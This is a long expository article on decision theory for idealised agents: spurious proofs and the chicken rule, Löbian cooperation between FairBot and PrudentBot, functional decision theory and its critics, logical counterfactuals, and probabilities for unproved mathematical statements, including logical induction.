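Proof-based UDT needs a definite outcome for each action, so it can't handle an environment with randomness. It may also find no useful proofs if other agents in the environment are searching for proofs about what it will do. Even when it has all the proofs it needs, its ability to predict others can be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which a person and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person knows the agent can predict her, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

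### The chicken rule

Slepnev's 2011 post contains an agent with an explicit rule against spurious proofs, which his collaborator Vladimir Nesov had worked out earlier that year. The agent has three steps:

1. If Peano arithmetic proves that A() doesn't return some action a, return a immediately.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a utility u for which Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = a, then U() = u".
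3. Return the action with the highest utility.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the agent never carries out this step, because any proof that triggered it would have a false conclusion. But the step's presence in the program guarantees that no such proof exists.

In Newcomb's problem, Peano arithmetic can prove from the code of U() that one-boxing pays 1,000,000 dollars and two-boxing pays 1,000, whatever else A() contains. If it could also prove that one-boxing pays 42 dollars, the two payoffs would contradict each other, so it could prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The agent would then one-box by the first step, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs and takes one box.

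Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studied what happens without the first step. His agent has a list of possible utilities for each action, and it records the first one that it can prove the action would give. Suppose the agent is choosing between the two bills, its list for the 5 starts with 5, and its list for the 10 starts with 0. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent doesn't take the 10, it would also prove that the 10 pays 0. The agent would then record 5 for the 5 and 0 for the 10, so it would take the 5. Peano arithmetic can formalise this reasoning, so it proves "if it is provable that the agent doesn't take the 10, then it doesn't take the 10". By Löb's theorem, it proves that the agent doesn't take the 10.

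This argument works only if Peano arithmetic can establish the order in which the agent searches, so Benson-Tilsen concludes that knowing its own search order can be dangerous for an agent. He also proved that, in his model, the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the first utility in each list. To guarantee the best action whatever the payoffs are, every list has to start with the highest possible utility, or with a symbol that ranks above all utilities. If an action's list starts lower, then for some payoffs the agent never takes that action, however high its own payoff. Starting with the highest utility has the same effect as the chicken rule, since an action the agent had ruled out would look unbeatable, so the agent would take it. Proof-based UDT behaves the same way when it starts with the best outcome.

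Benson-Tilsen isn't satisfied with the rule, because an agent that follows it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It's unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The natural equivalent is to take any action with probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, a quantity smaller than every positive real number. He takes his results as some evidence that a logically omniscient agent can't avoid limiting its self-knowledge, and as a reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty.

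### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem can also lead to good outcomes. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma once after reading each other's source code. The simplest way for such a program to cooperate safely is to do so only if the other program's code is identical to its own, but then even a trivial difference in the code makes both programs defect.

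Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so it isn't obvious what happens. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B "the second FairBot cooperates". From the two programs, Peano arithmetic proves

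□A → B and □B → A

If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B". Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. The two programs don't have to share a programming language or even a formal system.

Here a proof triggers the good action, whereas in the five-and-ten problem it triggers the bad one. The same reasoning applies to a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two of these programs would defect against each other, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. If it were provable that both defect, each would find a proof and defect, so by Löb's theorem it is provable that both defect.

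*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) describes a program closer to proof-based UDT. The program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate", and two copies of it cooperate with each other. It also has a version of the chicken rule built in, because if it could prove that it defects, it could also prove that conditional, and so it would cooperate.

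A drawback of FairBot is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against CooperateBot by comparing it to a cold virus. The virus could mutate into something much worse but almost certainly won't, and nobody thinks they should infect their friends in return.

PrudentBot therefore also checks that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against CooperateBot. The additional check needs a stronger formal system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This is because FairBot defects against DefectBot when there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano arithmetic alone can't prove that no such proof exists.

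No program, PrudentBot included, can be the best against every opponent, because an opponent can always reward or punish some arbitrary feature of another program's code. The same is true when programs respond only to what they can prove about each other's behaviour. If two such programs ever behave differently, a third program exists that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues also warn that their results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly very long computations, and they don't conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice.

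A program that has to finish can only search for proofs up to some length k. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) developed a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. In July 2026 the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof, and Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to check cooperation between programs with limited searches. Levine lists the size of k as an open problem. He also describes programs that simulate their opponents instead of looking for proofs, and that avoid an endless regress by sometimes acting without running the simulation.

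### Uncertainty about the hardware

A natural objection is that no real agent can be certain what it will do. Even if it knows its source code perfectly, its hardware might fail, so every action has a probability above zero and EDT never divides by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant reply that spurious proofs often survive a little uncertainty. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same argument within that 95%. They add that the Troll Bridge problem raises a similar difficulty for agents that reason with probabilities.

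Their second reply is that a conditional probability can be well defined and still be a bad guide to action. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Taking the right path would then be evidence of damage, and a damaged agent can expect many other things to go wrong. The agent may go left for this reason alone, even if the right path is better.

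Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and damage subtracts 100. There is a one-in-a-million chance that a cosmic ray damages the agent and sends it right. If the agent never goes right when undamaged, then going right implies damage, and EDT values the right path at 10 − 100 = −90. If it went right 1% of the time when undamaged, the probability of damage given that it went right would be only about 0.0001, and the right path would be worth about 9.99. The right path therefore looks bad to the agent that always goes left because that agent never takes it when undamaged. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the example, an agent that imagines taking the best action would conclude that a cosmic ray had hit it, and would pay a significant sum to be reset.

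CDT would avoid this mistake, because an intervention on the action doesn't change the probability of damage. But CDT requires a causal graph in which the action is a single node, and the agent's source code doesn't supply one. Another option is to force the agent to try each action occasionally, but this has its own difficulties.

Random errors cause further trouble when the agent has copies. One reader of Slepnev's post suggested giving the agent a very small chance of acting at random, and another answered that the copies would all have to make the same random choices. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem always two-boxes unless its hardware fails, and the predictor runs a separate copy of it. If a fault makes the agent one-box, the copy has almost certainly worked properly and two-boxed, so the opaque box is almost certainly empty. The agent therefore judges one-boxing to be nearly worthless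 and keeps two-boxing.

People also make strange predictions about actions they won't take. Someone who knows she will take the ten-dollar bill may think she would have to be blind to take the five. This does her no harm because the five is the worse option, whereas the agent that always goes left has made its strange prediction about the better option.

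## Reasoning about what would follow from a logical falsehood

An agent that avoids spurious proofs still has to compare the action it will take with the ones it won't. If the agent is a deterministic program A() that returns "defect", the comparison depends on sentences such as "if A() returned 'cooperate', the payoff would be 2". Such a sentence is a logical counterfactual, or counterpossible, which is a claim about what would be so if a logically false statement were true.

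Causal counterfactuals start from something possible. "If the student hadn't studied, she would have failed" describes a world that obeys the laws of logic and differs from ours in one event and its effects. A causal graph can also describe what would follow if a hardware failure made a machine running A() print "cooperate". But the failure wouldn't change the program's correct output, which is "defect" in every possible world, so a twin running the same program on a working machine would still defect.

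### When the "if" part is impossible

Classical logic can't separate good logical counterfactuals from bad ones, because anything follows from a logical falsehood. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) notes that mathematicians reason from such falsehoods in proofs by contradiction. They suppose that there is a largest prime, accept whatever follows, and stop when they reach a contradiction. If an agent in Newcomb's problem likewise supposed that its algorithm gave an output it doesn't give, it would have to conclude that the opaque box was full, that it was empty, and that it contained "a round square".

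People find some claims about what would follow from a logical falsehood much more sensible than others. P = NP is the statement that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think it is false, though nobody has proved this. Soares and Fallenstein observe that we can imagine the internet's encryption failing if P = NP, and that the thought would still seem right even if someone proved that P ≠ NP.

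The standard theory of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, doesn't capture this. On Lewis's version, "if X were true, Y would be true" holds if Y is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which X is true. If X is true in no possible world, the counterfactual is automatically true. It is then true that A() would have got 2 by cooperating, but also that it would have got 0, and that it would have got a million. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, accept that all counterpossibles are true and try to explain why some of them sound false. That may be right about English, but an agent can't use it to choose between actions.

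Other philosophers add impossible worlds, where contradictions can be true or laws of logic can fail. Daniel Nolan defended this approach in 1997 with an example about Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle. This is impossible with only a ruler and compass. Yet it seems true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America wouldn't have cared, and it seems false that they would have. Impossible worlds allow for the difference, because in the worlds most like ours where Hobbes succeeds, the children still know nothing about it.

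The approach needs a way to decide which impossible worlds are closest to ours. Nolan suggested that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one, but this doesn't rank the impossible worlds against each other. Suppose both twins in fact defect, and consider two impossible worlds where A() returns "cooperate". In the first, both twins cooperate and each gets 2. In the second, only the first twin cooperates, and it gets 0 because its twin defects despite running the same program. If the closest world is the one with the fewest changed events, it is the second, where only one twin's move changes, and the agent should defect. If the closest world is the one that keeps the rule that identical programs give identical outputs, it is the first, and the agent should cooperate. Adding impossible worlds lets the agent evaluate the counterfactual, but its decision depends on how those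 worlds are ranked.

### The graph behind functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) supply the missing information by adding nodes for the outputs of mathematical functions to Pearl's causal graphs. For example, one node might represent the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336. Two calculators computing this sum on opposite sides of the world would both depend on that node, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It includes ordinary causal dependence but excludes coincidences, such as both calculators being pink.

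Let V be the agent's utility, x its observations, P its probabilities and G its graph. CDT chooses the action a with the highest value of

E(V | do(action = a), x)

where E is the expected value, and FDT chooses the a with the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The agent now intervenes on the node for the output of its own decision function, given its inputs. It can include this node in its model without knowing the node's value, and quining lets the model refer to itself.

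In the twins' game, one arrow runs from the node for A() to the first player's move and another to the second player's move. Both moves have arrows to the payoff. The agent reasons as follows:

1. Set A() to "cooperate". The change passes along both arrows, so both players cooperate and the payoff is 2.
2. Set A() to "defect". Both players defect and the payoff is 1.
3. The first payoff is higher, so return "cooperate".

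A CDT agent with the same graph would intervene on its own move. This cuts the arrow from A() to that move and leaves the other player's move unchanged, so the agent defects.

FDT also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, so its prediction depends on the same node. Each option has the same expected value as under EDT. But in the toxoplasmosis problem, FDT agrees with CDT and pets the kitten. The parasite doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision, so no arrow leads from the decision to the infection.

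According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an FDT agent still takes one box after it realises that it will do so and that the box is almost certainly full. To evaluate two-boxing, it imagines its decision function returning "two boxes", and in that imagined case the prediction changes too. It doesn't simply add 1,000 dollars to what it expects to get. Levinstein and Soares (2020) set out the theory in a journal article, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which includes a case where they think the best action is causally dominated.

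### What the graph leaves out

This procedure works only if someone supplies the right graph. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that could take any logical sentence and work out what the world would be like if that sentence were true, but they didn't know how to define one. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no equivalent method for logical arrows. They called finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

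Soares and Fallenstein had already described two gaps, one of which is how to recognise the same algorithm in different physical processes. A detailed model of the world contains molecules or transistors but doesn't mark which of them are running A(). The opponent's version might be in another programming language, or its programmer might have disguised it. No general method can determine whether two arbitrary programs always give the same output, so even the complete code of both may not be enough to tell.

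The other gap is saying how changing one logical fact alters others. Their example is an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite the rest of the time. They think the graph should have an arrow from A() to the opponent's move and another from a source of randomness. With the usual payoffs, the agent then calculates:

- cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
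- defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

so it cooperates. A method that looks only for exact copies would find none, leave out the arrow, and recommend defecting. The strength of the connection matters too, because cooperating is better only if the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time.

If the opponent's program calls A() and then sometimes reverses the answer, the arrow is easy to justify. But the opponent might instead run a different program that never refers to A() and happens to agree with it on 80% of problems. That program's output on the present problem is also a fixed mathematical fact, and we can't determine from the rate of agreement whether it would change if A() returned something else. The same difficulty arises with an opponent who relies on a rough model of the agent, as most real predictions do.

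### Whether the supposition makes sense

Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, wrote that "we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions". An agent that supposes a false output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic implies a different output, so the agent gives probability 1 to some statements and less than 1 to one of their consequences, which violates the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which justifies maximising expected utility, also covers FDT. The violation undermines this claim, because the theorem assumes that an agent's degrees of belief obey those laws.

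He also asks what should stay fixed when we suppose that FDT returns a different answer in the present problem. If that also changes FDT's answer in another problem, the agent might choose an action in the present problem because of the benefits of a different action in the other one.

The philosopher William MacAskill raised a related objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). When he imagines that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he imagines a world with radically different laws of physics, no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value. If imagining a different output for FDT led to a similar world, every option except the one FDT actually selects would look worthless.

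Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be contradictory. They add that an FDT agent needs only a narrow kind of logical counterfactual, such as how a prediction of its action would change, and that people handle these fairly well. The comparison with mathematicians only partly supports them, because a mathematician can treat both answers to an unsettled conjecture as open, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect their agent to imagine a different output in Newcomb's problem even when it is nearly certain of its actual one.

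An agent could suppose something possible instead of a logical falsehood. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a reader suggested that an agent that knows what it will do should reason about someone almost like itself who acts differently. Garrabrant asked how one would do that. Schwarz similarly suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is true of some possible agents.

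Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a version in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. But the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function. For the prediction to match the action, the agent must also imagine the predictor behaving as if the actual function had a different output, which is the original problem again. Schwarz's suggestion works best when the agent's character caused the prediction, because a causal graph can then represent the connection. It helps less with a twin in a distant part of the universe whose program has a separate origin.

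### Algorithms in the eye of the interpreter

MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. He describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. The two are running different algorithms if the sign means the same thing in both countries, but the same algorithm if the foreign convention is reversed. Nothing about the machines themselves determines which reading is right, so FDT's advice would depend on an arbitrary choice of notation. Under some broad definitions of computation, part of the US economy might happen to run the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with its decision.

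He also points out that a predictor needn't run or represent the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English two, a predictor could do better than chance by asking about nationality. An FDT agent would treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes, although the case looks like an ordinary Newcomb problem. And if we gradually turned a simple physical cause into a sophisticated predictor, FDT's recommendation would have to switch from two boxes to one at some point, however small the steps.

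Demski replied that FDT was partly vague by design, because the term covers a family of theories, and that EDT also has problems when an agent can prove too much about its own actions. He had told MacAskill that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing in cases like the one about nationality. MacAskill thinks this makes the theory much less appealing, because the argument for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. The sharp switch is less troubling if dependence can be partial, as with the opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time. But a theory of partial dependence would have to specify the degree of dependence, which FDT doesn't do.

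### Whether FDT agents do better

The critics also reject FDT's recommendations. In MacAskill's Bomb problem, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will certainly burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs 100 dollars to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because a simulation of the agent took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends the left box, since an agent whose function returns "left" almost always finds no bomb there and saves 100 dollars. MacAskill objects that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one.

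Demski answers that the description of the problem includes the chances of the other situations the agent could have faced, and that a good decision rule does well across all of them. This is the idea behind choosing policies in advance. Another reader noted that what the simulation saw matters. If it saw an empty left box, an agent who sees a bomb knows it isn't the simulation and can take the right box without changing the prediction.

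Schwarz gives the example of a blackmail victim who can avoid ruin by paying one dollar and will never face a similar threat. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this victim is already being blackmailed, but he concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

In Schwarz's Procreation case, having children would make the agent miserable, but the agent's father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against children, the agent might never have existed, so FDT advises having them. As a result, FDT agents lead worse lives than CDT agents. One reader objected that if every generation reasoned identically, the regress would have no consistent beginning. Schwarz replied that he had meant only a probable connection between generations, and that the objection fails in that case.

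Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that it does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem they know of. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem, but admit they can't define fairness precisely. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take two boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the new problem, but people who would take one box in the original get $1,000, while those who would take two get $1,001,000. This is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the payoff depends on behaviour in another problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference, since the original predictor also rewards people for a disposition. A reader replied that people reward trustworthiness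 all the time and that vengeful demons are rare, which defends FDT by appeal to how the world happens to be.

More recent work has continued this dispute without supplying a theory of logical counterfactuals. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that both causal theorists and FDT's defenders declare which theory gets a case right without a measure of success. He proposes comparing the results if a whole population had to follow each theory. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that an agent who expected to be cloned before learning its role in a game would choose UDT over FDT as published. The objection may not apply to the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, which selects policies. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026) argues that FDT is too underspecified to give real recommendations and that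 the ones it supposedly gives are implausible. These two complaints are compatible only if every reasonable way of filling in the gaps still produces the implausible verdicts, such as the one about the bomb.

### Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

The same puzzle arises in physics. Suppose the past and the laws of nature together determine everything a person does. If she had acted differently, either the past or the laws would have been different. Lewis held that the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, and that a small violation of the actual laws would have led to the different act.

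The philosopher Arif Ahmed, in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, turned this into an argument against CDT. An agent who believes in determinism must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to make her take Bet 2 now:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | −10 |

She can't affect the past, so CDT treats the probability of P as fixed and recommends Bet 1, which is better by 9 whether P is true or false. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses 1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins 1, so EDT recommends Bet 2. To win 10, she would have to take Bet 1 in a world whose past and laws make her take Bet 2.

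Ahmed's other bet is on the laws themselves. In a simple version by Adam Elga, the agent is confident that a deterministic theory L is true, cares only about speaking the truth, and must say whether L is true. Let a true answer be worth 1 and a false one 0, and let q be her probability that she will say yes. We can ignore her small doubt about L.

- If she is going to say yes, her answer is true. On Lewis's account, L would have been false if she had said no, so "no" would have been true as well.
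- If she is going to say no, her answer is false. L would have been false if she had said yes, so "yes" would have been false too.

Both answers have a causal expected utility of q. A one-cent payment for saying no would make CDT recommend denying a theory she is confident is true.

A causal theorist could instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. But in Newcomb's problem the past includes the prediction, and the argument for two-boxing depends on holding the prediction fixed. Elga, who describes himself as a causal decision theorist, proved in 2022 that the conflict is general. If a theory ranks options by the expected utility the agent would assign on supposing that she takes each one, it cannot always require both the truthful answer about L and two-boxing wherever two-boxing is causally dominant.

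Some causal theorists reply that someone who is certain that the past determines her act doesn't face a real decision. This reply seems inadequate, because a person can think determinism very likely and still have to choose. Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson argued in 2021 that CDT should ignore counterfactuals that are irrelevant to deliberation. If the agent drops the two impossible combinations from the first bet, Bet 1 is worth −1 and Bet 2 is worth 1, so she takes Bet 2. J. Dmitri Gallow thinks such cases reveal a problem with theories of supposition rather than with CDT. These last two replies keep CDT by revising what it means to suppose an action, which FDT also hasn't fully worked out.

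Yudkowsky and Soares use determinism to defend FDT against the charge that its agents believe they can control mathematics. They argue that a deterministic CDT agent can take only one action yet imagines taking others, so it has the same difficulty with "control". They add that CDT agents imagine impossible things. Suppose Death perfectly predicts whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will meet him there. For one dollar, the man can buy a truly random coin that would give him a 50% chance of escaping. A CDT agent refuses the coin because it evaluates each city as if Death's location were independent of its choice, so it already acts as if it had at least a 50% chance of escaping.

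Schwarz denies that CDT has to suppose anything impossible. When we ask what would happen if a person took one box, we also imagine that her decision function returns "one box". This is reasonable for a person, because she could have had a different decision function. But if we define the agent as one particular program, it couldn't have returned anything other than what it actually returns.

### Correlation in place of counterfactuals

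EDT doesn't need any of these counterfactuals. Against the opponent who copies it 80% of the time, an EDT agent uses the 80% as a conditional probability and gets the same 1.6 and 1.4 as before. It doesn't have to find its algorithm inside the opponent or decide whether one logical fact depends on another. If a predictor relies on nationality, the agent only has to judge whether its choice is still evidence about the prediction, given everything else it knows. An agent that already knows it is Scottish may learn nothing more about the prediction from its choice, and then it takes both boxes.

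The price is that EDT also counts correlations that seem irrelevant. Soares and Fallenstein built their Evidential Blackmail problem to show this. An agent that trades shares believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends a message asking for 100 million dollars in exactly two cases:

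- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay if it gets the message
- there is a scandal, and the agent will not pay if it gets the message

The message explains this rule. An EDT agent that receives it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses 100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses 150 million. So it pays, although paying can't prevent a scandal.

An agent disposed to pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so its average loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars. An agent disposed to refuse loses money only if there is a scandal, so its average loss is 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million dollars. CDT refuses because the scandal doesn't depend on the payment. FDT refuses because changing its output changes whether the message arrives but not whether there is a scandal.

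Eells's defence of EDT, that a self-aware agent already has any bad news its action would give it, doesn't help here. Even if the agent knows its own desires perfectly, the message still makes paying evidence that there is no scandal. Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent can avoid this problem only by being certain it will refuse, so that it can't evaluate paying. They object that someone else would then have to work out the right action and give the agent that belief. Schwarz questions their account of such cases, since some philosophers allow probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero, and an undefined value isn't automatically lower than a defined one.

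A proponent of EDT can instead defend paying. Among agents that receive the message, those who pay always lose 100 million and those who refuse always lose 150 million. Nobody who gets the message both pays and suffers the scandal, because the researcher would not have sent it in that case. One-boxers argue similarly when they point to who leaves with the million. Opponents can reply that this comparison leaves out the agents who never got a message, including almost all of those who would refuse.

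The defender can also apply EDT before the message arrives. At that point, planning to refuse is better by $99.6 million, so an EDT agent that could bind itself to refuse would do so. This removes the blackmail by changing when the agent chooses, without using logical counterfactuals.

Some functional decision theorists hope for an evidential version of FDT, in which the agent conditions on its function's output instead of intervening on it. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2017 that they lacked a definition of conditional probability that worked when the statement about the output was false. An agent that hasn't finished computing its output could give such a statement a positive probability if it had a sound way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it can't yet prove or refute.

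## Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements

A person who hasn't seen how a coin landed gives heads a probability of 1/2. She might also give a probability of 1/10 to the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. She can't work out how the coin landed just by thinking, but she can work out the digit that way, because the definition of pi determines it. Her uncertainty about the coin is empirical, and her uncertainty about the digit is logical. Computer scientists' confidence that P ≠ NP is also a response to logical uncertainty.

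Empirical and logical uncertainty often occur together. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues give the example of a computer running a program we know. We may be unsure of its output because we didn't see the input, or because we haven't worked out what the program does with it.

### Why probability theory rules out logical uncertainty

Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, the digit is a 7" is a theorem, so "the digit is a 7" must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has a probability of 1. If the digit isn't a 7, the same argument shows that the probability of a 7 is 0. Either way, the person cannot answer 1/10 without breaking these laws.

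A probability distribution over sentences is coherent if it gives every provable sentence probability 1 and if, whenever A and B provably can't both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. An agent with coherent beliefs is therefore logically omniscient. If the agent is a deterministic program that knows its own code, it is already certain of its action, and EDT can't evaluate the alternatives.

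Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, has the same difficulty. In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka noticed that in these systems an agent typically knows everything that follows from what it knows. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) points out that this closure under implication is only one form of the problem. A system may also require an agent that knows a sentence to know every logically equivalent one. Any solution has to avoid idealising the agents too much while still leaving them some logical ability.

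The usual argument for coherence is that an agent with incoherent probabilities is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent considers fair but that is certain to lose it money. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that this sets an implausibly high standard. A bookmaker who has calculated that the digit isn't a 7 can sell our person, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is, and she is certain to lose her ten cents. She would have to know all of mathematics to be safe from every such bookmaker.

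### Earlier proposals

The statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that coherence requires logical omniscience, and he proposed a weaker condition for limited reasoners. Ian Hacking's 1967 version replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. Someone who hasn't noticed that A implies B may consider A more probable than B, but has to correct this once she notices.

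Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that "A implies B" could be a basic sentence with its own probability. His agent knows how "and", "or" and "not" work, and knows that B is true if A and "A implies B" both are, but may be unsure which implications hold. He wanted to explain how a new theory can gain support from facts that scientists already knew. Astronomers had known about the oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, and the new information was that his theory implied it. In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed working with a limited stock of sentences and requiring coherence only with respect to proofs that stay within the stock. If calculating the digit requires sentences outside the stock, coherence allows a probability of 1/10.

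Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing a constraint until someone proves the implication leaves open what an agent should believe before then. For example, Hacking's condition would allow our person to give the digit a probability of either 1/10 or 9/10.

Another approach keeps coherence and looks for a good prior. A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that contains, for every sentence, either it or its negation. A probability distribution over the complete theories that include Peano arithmetic gives coherent probabilities when each sentence is assigned the total probability of the theories that contain it. In 2012 Abram Demski described a process that builds such a theory by drawing sentences at random, with short ones more likely, and keeping each one unless it contradicts those already kept.

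In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues added a requirement that Gaifman had formulated in 1964: the probability that every number has some property must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers have it. Confirming instances can then bring an agent as close as we like to certainty about a general law. But Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that, in arithmetic, the requirement forces every statement to have probability 0 or 1.

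Some sentences have the form "some number has property F", where a calculation can check whether any given number has F. If such a sentence is true, Peano arithmetic proves it, so its probability is 1. If it is false, Peano arithmetic refutes every instance, so "one of the first n numbers has F" has probability 0 for every n, and Gaifman's condition gives the sentence probability 0. The same reasoning extends to sentences with more layers of "every" and "some", one layer at a time. Every truth of arithmetic therefore gets probability 1, including those that Peano arithmetic can't prove. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so no program can compute these probabilities or even approximate them in the limit.

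### Why no coherent prior is computable

Dropping Gaifman's condition helps, but not enough. Mercier and colleagues prove that no computable distribution over the sentences of arithmetic is coherent. Suppose that a program could calculate one to any desired accuracy. We could then use it as follows:

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic in some order.
2. For each sentence in turn, consider adding it or its negation to the sentences chosen so far. The probabilities of the two resulting combinations add up to the probability of what we already have, which is above zero, so at least one of them is above zero too.
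3. Calculate both more and more accurately until one is clearly above zero, and add that sentence.

The chosen sentences never contradict each other or Peano arithmetic, because a contradiction would have probability zero. They also decide every sentence of arithmetic. We would therefore have a program that lists a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

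The best we can get is a distribution that a program approximates in the limit, such as Demski's prior. Mercier and colleagues construct others and find them "wholly unsatisfying". We don't know at any finite stage how close the approximation is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know how quickly their estimates improve as data accumulate.

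Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that gradually learns logic. They suggest allowing inconsistent sets of sentences as possible worlds, and requiring only that an agent that has learned A and "A implies B" can conclude B. They don't discuss logical induction, which is computable and learns logic, though its beliefs are not fully coherent at any finite time.

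### The logical induction market

A program such as FairBot with a limited proof search either finds a proof within its budget or doesn't, which Levine calls a binary distinction. Logical induction, as defined by Garrabrant and colleagues, instead gives each sentence a price that changes from day to day.

- **The deductive process** publishes a growing list of theorems. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n symbols.
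- **The market** sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence each day. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a probability.
- **A trader** is a rule that states each day how many shares to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day. An efficient trader takes an amount of time to produce its order that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

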